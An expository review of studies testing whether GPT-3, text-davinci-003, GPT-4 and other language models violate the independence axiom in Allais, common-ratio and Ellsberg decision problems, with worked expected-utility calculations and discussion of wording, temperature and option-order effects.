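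Noise could explain the large shift in the third pair, which resembles a human effect. The two options have equal expected value, and dividing the chances by 450 shrinks any difference in utility by the same factor. A logistic chooser who takes the riskier option 6% of the time in the first choice would take it 49.8% of the time in the second, and GPT-3 took it 49.3% of the time. Noise doesn't explain the result in the standard common-ratio problem, where it should have raised the 28% to about 44%.

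The riskier option did not win a majority in any of these pairs, so GPT-3 does not show the effect on the strong test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend. At temperature 1, if the two answers are independent, the common-consequence problem produces the Allais pattern in 31% of pairs of answers and the reversed pattern in 13%. Near temperature 0, the same model chooses the safe option in both questions every time, which satisfies the axiom. Whether an experimenter reports a violation could therefore depend on the temperature setting alone.

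Binz and Schulz also ask whether GPT-3 counts as one participant or many when interpreting these percentages. It is a single model, but it learned to imitate text by many people. A 39% chance of the riskier answer could represent one person who is unsure, or a group in which 39 people in 100 are sure of that answer. The Allais pattern means something different in each case, because a group of perfectly consistent people can produce any single percentage.

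A small experiment on the online forum LessWrong, *Risk aversion and GPT-3* (casualphysicsenjoyer, 2022), suggests how strong the caution was. It offered the model a 50% chance of a prize or a sure payment of half the prize, reduced by a discount. GPT-3 preferred the sure payment at discounts of up to 80%, and the size of the prize made little difference. With a $100 prize, that means taking $10 over a 50% chance of $100. GPT-3 was far more cautious than the logarithmic chooser with $50,000 from the first section, who would turn down the $10.

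### How wording changed the answers

GPT-3's answers were sensitive to changes that should not matter. Among the gambles, the clearest example is a two-level game that tests the isolation effect. The game has a 75% chance of ending at the first level with nothing. Otherwise the player gets either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and must choose between these before the game starts. The overall odds are a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, the same as in the scaled-down common-ratio choice. GPT-3 took the riskier option with probability 22% when the prompt gave those odds directly and 67% when it described the two levels.

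People make the opposite change. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the sure 3,000 in the two-level game, as if the first level were not there. For GPT-3, the change is large enough to affect whether its choices fit independence. The model leans safe in both choices when the scaled-down choice has its usual wording. When that choice has two levels, the model leans safe in the sure pair and risky in the scaled-down pair, which is the Allais pattern. Mongin's warning that a violation of independence also depends on treating one-stage and two-stage gambles alike is therefore especially relevant to this model.

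Binz and Schulz found the same fragility in a well-known logic puzzle, where the subject sees four cards and has to say which ones to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 answered correctly when the cards were in the order A, K, 4, 7, but incorrectly when they were in the order 4, 7, A, K.

They also varied the gamble prompts in twelve ways, by asking a question or making a request, using dollars, euros or unnamed coins, and labelling the options F and J or 1 and 2. On 2,500 of the gambles, ten of the twelve versions did better than chance but worse than people, and the other two did no better than chance. Questions worked better than requests. This check is reassuring about average performance, but it measured regret, not the six effects, so it doesn't show that the certainty effect would persist if the labels changed.

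*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* reports a later experiment in which a GPT model made budget choices. The consistency of its choices did not depend on temperature, but it fell sharply when the researchers described prices differently or had the model choose from a short list of options instead of dividing the budget freely.

### A violation in the opposite direction

Text-davinci-003 is a GPT-3.5 model, one of a series OpenAI made by training GPT-3 models further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters liked. *A Simple Test* reports that this model, like people, violated independence in the Allais problem, but in the opposite direction. According to the abstract, the difference is that people become "more risk-seeking" while GPT "displays more risk aversion".

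This wording fits a violation of the axiom only if it describes a change between the two choices, with people taking more risk in the scaled-down pair than in the sure pair and the model taking less. The model's pair of answers would then be risky-safe (1B and 2A). Greater caution throughout would not be enough, because a chooser who always takes the safe option satisfies the axiom.

In both choices, the riskier option lowers the chance of $1 million by 11 percentage points and adds a 10% chance of $5 million. The reversed chooser accepts that trade when it puts a certain $1 million at risk but refuses it when the chance of $1 million was only 11% to begin with, which seems backwards to most people.

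A model can violate independence in "the opposite direction" without the reversed pattern being the most common of the four. Suppose a model takes the safe option 60% of the time in the sure pair and 90% of the time in the scaled-down pair. If its answers are statistically independent, 54% of its answer pairs are safe-safe, 36% are reversed and only 6% show the Allais pattern. Most of its answer pairs are then consistent with the axiom, even though the model violates it in the reversed direction overall.

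A model that chooses by expected value answers risky-risky, so calculating averages cannot produce the reversed pattern. Prospect theory's usual weights cannot produce it either. Reversing both inequalities in the condition for the Allais pattern gives

[w(0.11) − w(0.10)]v(1) > w(0.10)[v(5) − v(1)] > [1 − w(0.99)]v(1),

so the step from 10% to 11% would have to carry more weight than the step from 99% to certainty. On the typical curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the first step has a weight of 0.009 and the second a weight of 0.088. The condition fails by a factor of ten, whatever value the chooser puts on the prizes.

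### Other explanations

Some weighting curves do satisfy the condition. With w(p) = √p, which overweights all probabilities, the step from 10% to 11% has a weight of 0.015 and the last step, from 99% to 100%, has a weight of 0.005. The very cautious chooser from the first section, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, then values 1B above 1A (19.19 to 19.05) but 2A above 2B (6.32 to 6.26), which is the reversed pattern. With this curve, the pattern appears only if the utility of $5 million is between 1.6% and 4.9% higher than that of $1 million, so the chooser has to be optimistic about odds and almost indifferent to money beyond the first million.

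A related model gives a little evidence against this explanation. In *An Unexpected GPT-3 Decision in a Simple Gamble*, a blog post that draws on the same code as the LessWrong experiment, text-davinci-002 had to say whether raising a chance of winning from 0% to 5% or from 5% to 10% was the better improvement. It put more than 90% of its probability on the second option. The square-root curve instead gives more than twice as much weight to the rise from 0% to 5%. The author suspected that the model might have misunderstood "improvement", and a commenter warned that models trained on human feedback often put very high probabilities on an answer for no good reason.

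Stronger evidence comes from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which tested text-davinci-003 itself among several models. It gave them choices built like Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, using 504 prompts in which the safe option was certain and 336 in which it was not. Each model's score is its share of safe choices in the first set minus its share in the second, so a positive score means that the model, like people, chooses the safe option more often when it is certain.

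| Model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-002 | Following instructions | 0.24 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 |

A score of 0.67 means that text-davinci-003 chose the safe option at least 67% of the time when that option was certain and at most 33% of the time when it wasn't. Its majority choice therefore switched, which meets the strong test. Ordinary noise can't easily produce such a switch, and neither can a habit of picking the first or last option, because Itzhak and colleagues used every order of the options. They attribute the rise in scores to the further training, although OpenAI never published everything that differs between the three models.

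The same model showed a strong human pattern in the common-ratio problem and a reversed one in Allais's own problem. A chooser can show one effect without the other, and human experiments have found a similar split when researchers moved away from Allais's numbers. But the square-root curve cannot explain both results because, like the p² curve in the first section, it produces no common-ratio effect, and a single curve that explained both would need a more awkward shape. It seems more likely that the model was responding to something in the way the Allais problem was written.

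One possible explanation for the reversed pattern is the order of the options. Itzhak and colleagues found that davinci, in a different task, picked the last option almost every time. That habit would produce safe-safe or risky-risky if the safer option kept its place in both pairs. It would produce the reversed pattern only if the safer option came first in the sure pair and last in the scaled-down pair. The labels could also explain the pattern. Experimenters often call the four gambles A, B, C and D, and a model that tended to pick the two middle letters would answer B and C, which in the standard layout means the riskier option followed by the safer one. Swapping the order and the letters would reveal either habit.

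It is also plausible that the model misread option 1B, which has three branches. The 1% chance of nothing matters most to a cautious chooser. A model that overlooked it would be left with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which looks at least as good as a sure million in every case, so it would choose 1B. If it then chose cautiously in the scaled-down pair, as GPT-3 did in most of the problems about gains, it would choose 2A.

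Even a slight misreading is enough to matter, because the probabilities in the Allais gambles differ so little. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that, in a variant of these gambles, changing the mixture probabilities by 0.02 reconciles a prospect-theory chooser with an approximate version of independence. However, GPT-3 faced an equally small chance of winning nothing in Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem and still assigned 80% probability to the sure payment. That gamble offered at most $100 more than the sure payment, so there was less reason to take it.

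Noise is a weaker candidate, because simple noise doesn't favour either direction in Allais's own problem. It can favour the reversed direction only if the model makes more errors in the sure pair, perhaps because a three-branch gamble is harder to judge than a two-branch one. A generally cautious model would then choose the safe option less often in the sure pair than in the scaled-down pair, as in the 60% and 90% example. That fits both the abstract's phrase about risk aversion and the caution of the earlier models. This kind of noise and the missed 1% branch are probably the simplest explanations, but neither has direct evidence behind it.

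### What remains of the two results

OpenAI shut down these GPT-3 and text-davinci models in January 2024, so nobody can rerun the Allais problem on them with the options swapped or the long gamble rewritten. Current models choose very differently. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took the gamble on more than 94% of the trials in which it had the higher expected value. GPT-3's choice of $10 over an even chance of $100 is therefore no guide to how such models would choose.

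Text-davinci-003 violated independence in the Allais problem in the less common direction. This is evidence against an assumption that researchers may make when they use language models in place of human subjects, namely that a model trained on human writing makes human mistakes and will violate independence in the familiar way. The result still counts against that assumption even if it came only from a quirk in how the model read the question, because a researcher collecting simulated survey answers would have recorded the same wrong pattern.

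Binz and Schulz's results also suggest that experimenters need to report more than whether a model shows the Allais pattern. Itzhak and colleagues found that text-davinci-003's score fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when one unrelated example, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, came before the gamble. When effects vary this much, a yes or no answer means little without the wording, the option order, the temperature and the share of answers in each of the four patterns.

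## GPT-4: consistent answers to the Allais problems

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since replaced it several times. *A Simple Test* had found that its predecessor, text-davinci-003, violated independence in the opposite direction from people. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, a 2024 paper from the Cognitive Science Society's conference, reports that GPT-4 avoided both the common-consequence and the common-ratio violation. GPT-4 failed Daniel Ellsberg's classic problem about unknown odds until the researchers added general principles of rational choice to the prompt.

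A model passes an Allais test by choosing the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. *On rereading Savage* (2021) stresses that the usual explanation of the paradox has nothing to do with risk aversion. So GPT-4's pass alone does not show whether it chose the safer options or the riskier ones. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment that did not test independence.

### How cautious GPT-4 was

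In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases. They wrote each test in three ways: the psychologists' original wording, a story about stock or purchasing, and a story about another part of running a business. They sent each prompt 30 times in separate calls at temperature 1.

One test used Kahneman and Tversky's choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, along with the same choice for losses.

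| Choice | Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of $4,000 | Original | No clear preference | Sure gain |
| Same | Choosing a supplier | No clear preference | Sure gain |
| Same | Expanding a plant | Gamble | Gamble |
| Lose $3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of losing $4,000 | All three | Sure loss | Sure loss |

GPT-4 preferred the sure $3,000, and the preference was significant at the 0.001 level. If all 30 replies named an option, GPT-4 chose the $3,000 in at least 25 of them (83%), about the same as the 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects who did.

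With losses, GPT-4 accepted the sure loss, as only 8% of the human subjects did. Its pair of answers is easier to defend than the majority's, because anyone for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the last will prefer a sure loss of $3,000 to a gamble that loses $3,200 on average, and may well prefer the sure gain too.

A second test compared a lottery with an even chance of $5.50 or $4.50 to a riskier one with an even chance of $9 or $1. Both are worth $5 on average. Chen and colleagues then raised the $9 to $9.50, which made the riskier lottery worth $5.25. GPT-4 chose the safer lottery in both versions. In the original wording, it chose the riskier lottery less often than GPT-3.5 did, by 84% in the first version and 93% in the second.

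A habit of picking one letter cannot explain GPT-4's preference for safer choices, because the safer choice was option A in the lottery test and option B in the $3,000 test. Such a habit might explain GPT-3.5's preference for the riskier lottery, because that lottery and the sure loss GPT-3.5 also favoured were both option B in the published prompts.

The lottery choice implies great caution if it reflects a preference about wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of w dollars prefers the narrow lottery when (w + 5.5)(w + 4.5) is larger than (w + 9.5)(w + 1), which requires w to be below $30.50. A person that poor, with that utility, would also accept $274 in place of a 50% chance of $3,000. GPT-4 may have been that cautious, but it seems more likely that it was following something like a rule against spread-out prizes and not valuing them on a single scale.

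The expansion story supports the same conclusion. It had the same sums and odds as the supplier story, and both described a company's profit, yet GPT-4 chose the sure thing in the supplier story and the gamble in the expansion story. The supplier story mentioned defective parts and a reliable current supplier, while the expansion story described investing to expand capacity. GPT-4 could have passed an Allais test in either story, by choosing the safe option twice in the first and the risky option twice in the second, but no single utility function for money could explain both sets of answers.

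GPT-4 was more rational than GPT-3.5 in some respects but not all. It made fewer arithmetical errors and always correctly answered a problem about false positives in a medical test. But when asked to write down 50 random coin tosses, it alternated between heads and tails even more than GPT-3.5, which already alternated too often. INFORMS, the study's publisher, reported human-like biases in about half the tests in its announcement, *AI Thinks Like Us*.

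### Why a strong taste for safety fits the axiom

Chen and colleagues counted GPT-4's choice of the sure $3,000 as irrational because the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. *Decision-Making Paradoxes* instead tested whether the model's choices were consistent with each other, which they can be even if the model prefers the sure $3,000.

Dividing both chances of winning by four does not change which option an expected-utility maximizer chooses. In both pairs, the choice depends on whether the utility of $3,000 is more than 80% of the utility of $4,000. The table gives each option's expected utility for three such maximizers, with the utility of winning nothing set to zero.

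| Chooser | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility equals the prize in dollars | 3,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 | Risky-risky |
| Utility is the square root of the prize | 54.8 | 50.6 | 13.7 | 12.6 | Safe-safe |
| Every prize has a utility of 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Safe-safe |

The last chooser wants only to win something and doesn't care how much. It would take a guaranteed dollar over a 99% chance of a million, which is about as strong a preference for certainty as possible. It still satisfies independence, because it gives each percentage point of probability the same weight anywhere between 0 and 100%.

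GPT-4 passed the conference paper's common-ratio test. If it took the sure $3,000 there, as it did with the original wording in Chen and colleagues' experiment, it must also have taken the 25% chance of $3,000, which would make it safe-safe. This inference combines two experiments, and GPT-4's switch in the expansion story shows that a change of wording could easily invalidate it. Chen and colleagues' main experiment had no scaled-down pair, so it could not have detected a contradiction in GPT-4's choices.

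GPT-4o, released in 2024, would probably also answer consistently, but with the opposite choices. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) estimated the sure amounts that the model treated as equal in value to various gambles, and they were almost the same as the gambles' expected values. A model that values gambles this way and chooses accordingly would take the 80% chance of $4,000 and then the 20% chance.

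### Whether GPT-4 overvalued certainty

One of Chen and colleagues' other tests comes closer to testing whether a model gives extra weight to certainty itself, which is different from being cautious. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, a person forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Going from four bullets to three lowers the chance of death by one-sixth, as does going from one to none, but people would pay more to remove the last bullet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer.

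Chen and colleagues treated equal payment as the unbiased answer, but if money is worthless to the dead, expected utility theory recommends paying more when there are four bullets. Removing the only bullet raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so the person will pay until the utility of their remaining money falls to 5/6 of what it was. Going from four bullets to three raises the chance from 2/6 to 3/6, so the person will pay until that utility falls to 2/3 of what it was. The human answer therefore departs from the theory further than Chen and colleagues' standard implies.

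In the business versions, GPT-4 leaned the other way. In one, a product needed parts from two suppliers, one late two-thirds of the time and the other one-sixth of the time. GPT-4 preferred reducing the first supplier's risk of delay to one-half over eliminating the second's. Chen and colleagues recorded this as a distortion, but it is the right choice if the delays are independent. It raises the chance that both suppliers deliver on time from 28% to 42%, while eliminating the second's delays raises it only to 33%.

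The other business version, about repair technicians, gives better evidence against a certainty effect. Training one more technician lowered the chance of a long breakdown by the same one-twelfth in both scenarios, and in one of them it removed the risk. GPT-4 put more value on the improvement that left some risk, whereas a chooser with the human certainty effect would have put more value on removing it.

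Chen and colleagues suspect that the mention of death in the roulette question triggered GPT-4's safety training. This seems the best explanation, and some replies did refuse to state a preference. In these results, GPT-4 favored safe options in many settings but did not consistently overweight the final increase in probability to certainty, which fits its success on the Allais problems.

### Why Ellsberg's problem was harder

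GPT-4 failed Ellsberg's problem, which has the same logical structure as Allais's, and this failure is a clue to how it passed the Allais problems. In Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is one of the colours marked for that bet below.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
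|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| C | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| D | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C, because those bets have known odds. But choosing A implies that red is more likely than black, and choosing D implies the opposite. Yellow pays the same in both bets of a pair, like the shared prize in Allais's problem, so each choice should depend only on whether red or black is more likely. This requirement is Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for choices where the odds aren't given.

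GPT-4 probably did not pass the Allais problems by ignoring whatever the two options share, because that method would also have solved the Ellsberg problems, which it did not solve. It may instead have followed a simple cautious rule of taking the option with the highest guaranteed chance of winning something.

- In the Allais gambles, that means 1A (100% against 99%) and 2A (11% against 10%).
- In the common-ratio gambles, it means the sure $3,000 and the 25% chance of $3,000.
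- In Ellsberg's urn, bet A guarantees a one-third chance and B guarantees none, while D guarantees two-thirds and C only one-third, so the rule picks A and D.

This cautious rule alone would produce two passes and a failure, and calculating expected values could too. If the unknown balls are split evenly, A and B are each worth $33.33 and C and D are each worth $66.67, so a model that calculates expected values would find two ties, which even a slight dislike of unknown odds would break. Nobody has tested either explanation on GPT-4, and the cautious rule doesn't explain why GPT-4 gambled in the expansion story.

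Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Ellsberg's urn problem, and it clearly switched towards known odds. It did the same in a story about preparing for new government standards, but switched towards the unknown odds in a story about importing fruit. GPT-3.5 showed little of this pattern, mostly because, unlike GPT-4, it often failed to understand that the black and yellow balls add up to 60.

In *Decision-Making Paradoxes*, GPT-4 answered the Ellsberg problem correctly after the researchers gave it high-level principles. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser, because it shows that GPT-4 could apply a principle it had not used unprompted. By contrast, most of Slovic and Tversky's subjects still ended with the Allais pattern after reading an argument against it. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, so it may have changed its answers whether or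 not the principles had any merit. A fairer comparison with people would also give the model an argument for the inconsistent choices, to see whether it follows that just as readily.

### What a pass on two problems can miss

GPT-4's two consistent pairs of answers rule out a contradiction only at the prizes and odds tested, and some evidence suggests that it could have contradicted itself at others. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* cites a 2024 study by Ross and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 gave too little weight to low probabilities and too much to high ones, the reverse of the typical human distortion. GPT-4o showed no distortion.

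A chooser with distorted probabilities violates independence somewhere, but it can pass both famous problems. To see how, take the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992,

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

They estimated γ at 0.61 for people's choices about gains. Setting γ to 1.5 gives a curve of the kind Ross and colleagues described, though this value is an illustration, not an estimate for GPT-4. On this curve, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.827, a 25% chance 0.148 and a 20% chance 0.103. The example also assumes that the value of a prize is the square root of its amount.

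| Sure prize | Value of the sure prize | Value of 80% chance of $4,000 | Value of 25% chance of the same prize | Value of 20% chance of $4,000 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 8.1 | 6.5 | Safe-safe |
| $2,500 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 | Risky-safe |

The chooser's answers are consistent with independence in Allais's own problem, where it takes 1B and 2B, and in Kahneman and Tversky's problem with a sure prize of $3,000. When that prize is lowered to $2,500, the chooser violates independence in the opposite direction from the usual Allais pattern. A strong taste for safety can hide a distortion like this, because the chooser prefers the safe option in both pairs by too wide a margin for the distortion to change its choices.

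Cruder rules can also give consistent answers to both Allais problems. A model that always picks the largest possible prize chooses the riskier option each time, and a third pair of gambles is needed to show that its rule violates independence. Suppose the shared 89% chance of $1 million in the problem with the sure option becomes an 89% chance of $5 million. Both options can then pay $5 million, so the rule has no preference between them, although independence requires it to keep preferring the riskier one.

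GPT-4's pass would have carried more weight if the test had varied the prizes and odds until the model switched from the safe option to the risky one, and checked that it switched at the same point in the sure pair and the scaled-down pair. This would also have made it less likely that the model was repeating a solution from its training data. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach to the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite although people will pay only a small sum to play. It tests whether models still bid coherently when the structure of the game changes, since a human-looking bid in the original game could have many causes.

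Another test is to ask for the same preference in a different form. The LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* asked newer models both to choose between two gambles and to price each one. One gamble offered a good chance of a smaller prize, and the other a smaller chance of a larger prize. Choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The models seldom went wrong when one gamble was better in every respect, so they understood the gambles well enough. A model like that could give safe-safe answers to every Allais pair and still put a higher price on the gambles it had turned down.

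## Twelve models from four companies: larger models give more human answers

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions from psychology. On questions about preferences, the newer and larger models were less rational by the standard of expected utility theory and tended to answer more like most people do. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, they were correct more often. None of the preference questions is an Allais pair, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether models violate the independence axiom.

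### The models and the method

Bini and colleagues chose three models from each company.

| Company | Older model | Newer large model | Newer small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |

All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model, the kind that writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. The prompt also asked for the choice before any explanation, so written reasoning could not have influenced it. It then asked for a confidence level, an explanation of under 50 words, and a label saying whether the reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical.

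Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times and classified each reply as rational, human-like (irrational and matching most people's answer) or neither. When a question had two linked choices, they put both in one prompt and instructed the model to treat them as separate. The model's first answer was therefore in the context when it wrote its second, which should make consistency easier than in two separate conversations.

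The temperature was 0.5. An answer that a model would give 70% of the time at temperature 1 appears about 84% of the time at 0.5, which is probably one reason so many of the results are exactly 0% or 100%.

### Preferences and beliefs move in opposite directions

Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across all four companies, the changes in percentage points were as follows.

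| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large models against small ones of the same generation | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

The evidence that newer models answer preference questions more like people is stronger than the evidence that larger models do. Larger models were clearly less rational on these questions, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. Both preference results also rest on only six questions, each asked in one wording, so a single unusual question can change the average a lot.

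Bini and colleagues found a similar pattern in an investment task that Bose and colleagues had given to people in 2022. People put more money into a stock when the most eye-catching days on its price chart were good. Small models tended to do the opposite, and large models moved in the human direction. But in one version of the analysis, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still invested slightly less in such stocks, and only Claude 3 Opus invested more. In that version, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also followed prospect theory's valuation of the stocks less closely than their smaller counterparts did. A second version found no significant drop.

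### What the six preference questions test

The table shows how often the four newer large models gave the human-like answer.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts of $1,000 and $2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| One-in-a-thousand gain and loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five-minute drive to save $5 | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
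| $100, or $110 a day later | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Known or unknown urn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kahneman and Tversky's gift problem has two versions. In the first, people are given $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, they are given $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and the gamble in the second.

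This is a reaction to framing, a different failure from breaking independence. Independence links choices between different gambles, whereas here only the description of the gambles changes. Someone can fail either test and pass the other. For example, a person might value a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size, without distorting probabilities. To this person, the sure gain is worth 22.4 and the gamble 15.8, while the sure loss is worth −22.4 and the gamble −15.8. This person gives the human answers but would pass every Allais test, because each percentage point of probability counts the same. The chooser from the first section, with $50,000, logarithmic utility and the weighting curve p², shows the Allais pattern but takes the sure amount in both versions here, because only final wealth matters to that chooser.

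The two options also have the same expected value, so a model that chose by expected value could give the same pair of answers as humans just by breaking ties.

A single choice cannot violate independence, and turning down the even bet is not necessarily irrational. A person with logarithmic utility should refuse it if they have less than $1,100.

**The one-in-a-thousand gain and loss.** This question, also from Kahneman and Tversky, is the closest to the usual explanation of the Allais paradox, that people overweight small probabilities. The model chose between $5 for certain and a 0.1% chance of $5,000, and then between losing $5 for certain and a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. People tend to gamble on the gain and accept the small sure loss, as they do when they buy lottery tickets and insurance. Prospect theory attributes both choices to this overweighting. The probability-weighting curve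 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 gives a 0.1% chance a weight of about 1.4%, and it also produces the Allais pattern.

None of the four large models gave the human pair of answers even once in 100 attempts. GPT-4 gave the rational answer 92% of the time and Llama 3 70B 28% of the time, while every reply from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro counted as neither human nor rational. If the rational answer is the cautious option both times, as it is in the gifts problem, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always risked losing $5,000 to avoid a sure loss of $5. Overweighting small probabilities would have made them more likely to accept the sure loss. This is the study's most important result for the Allais paradox, and it goes against the general trend of larger models giving more human answers.

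Even the human answers to this question don't prove a violation of independence, because someone who values a gain at its square and a loss at minus its square would give the same answers without distorting any probability.

The questions about the drive and the delayed payment don't involve risk. In the first, people are more willing to drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one. Savage's story about the car radio involves the same mistake. In the second, people often prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

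In the urn problem, the model chose between bets on two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls (C) and one with 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours (U). Bet R1 pays $20 if a ball drawn from C is red, and R2 pays $20 if a ball drawn from U is red. B1 and B2 are the same bets on black. All four large models gave the human answer every time, choosing C over U for both red and black. Listing the four possible results of drawing one ball from each urn shows how these two choices contradict each other.

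| Ball from C | Ball from U | R1 | R2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | $20 | $20 | nothing | nothing |
| Red | Black | $20 | nothing | nothing | $20 |
| Black | Red | nothing | $20 | $20 | nothing |
| Black | Black | nothing | nothing | $20 | $20 |

In the choice between R1 and R2, the top and bottom rows pay the same whichever bet the model takes. The choice therefore depends on the middle rows, and preferring R1 implies judging the second row likelier than the third. Preferring B1 implies the opposite. Like Ellsberg's three-colour urn, this question tests Savage's sure-thing principle, so of the six it comes closest to testing independence. But anyone who thinks that red and black are equally likely in urn U should be indifferent in both choices, and the prompt made the model name one bet. A weak habit of picking the known urn, or the bet listed first, would be enough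 to produce this result.

Bini and colleagues took two questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article but left out its common-consequence and common-ratio problems, so their study has no model-by-model results on a question with an Allais structure.

Itzhak and colleagues fill part of this gap for GPT-4. They gave its March 2023 version the common-ratio prompts they had used on text-davinci-003, with one unrelated example before each gamble because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose without one. GPT-4 chose the safe option 20 percentage points more often when that option was certain, compared with 43 points for text-davinci-003 in the same format. GPT-4, which passed the common-ratio test in *Decision-Making Paradoxes*, shifted in the human direction here, but this isn't strong evidence of a violation. In the second section, a chooser with ordinary expected-utility preferences and random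 errors showed a drop of 23 points. Itzhak and colleagues removed most random variation by having their instruction-trained models give the most likely answer each time, but differences in wording could have a similar effect, because they can more easily change a choice between options that are close in value.

### Telling a model to use expected utility

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers by adding a sentence that asked the model to answer as a rational investor who decides by expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by about 3 on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Telling the models to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

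These effects are small, given that the large models answered many of the preference questions irrationally more than half the time. However, a few large changes could produce a small average effect. Twelve models and six questions make 72 combinations, and if the sentence had completely reversed the answers in three of them, the average would have risen by 4.2 points.

The sentence also made the models 11 points more likely to label their reasoning as analytical and 7 points more likely to report high confidence. Once Bini and colleagues controlled for both, the sentence had almost no effect of its own. They conclude that role prompts work through confidence and type of reasoning, but the models wrote these labels after choosing, so the labels may only describe the answers.

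More detailed prompts did not help on the three questions about prospect theory (the gifts, the even bet, and the one-in-a-thousand gain and loss). Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no significant difference. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points compared with the single sentence. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload, or the models may have followed the summary's account of how people choose instead of the instruction to avoid those mistakes.

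In *Decision-Making Paradoxes*, by contrast, general principles were enough to correct GPT-4's answer to an Ellsberg problem. Stating a principle that applies directly to the choice may help more than naming a theory, particularly a theory that allows both cautious and bold answers. Neither study tested the prompts on models that had failed an Allais problem.

### Whether human feedback explains the pattern

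Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer and larger models answer preference questions more like people partly because they rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that human raters like. This is plausible because raters can check the answer to a probability question, but a choice between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000 has no correct answer, so they may reward whichever answer appeals to them.

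Their data cannot test this, because all twelve models had this training and the study does not measure how much each received. The models also differ in other ways. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. A proper test would compare the same model before and after the extra training.

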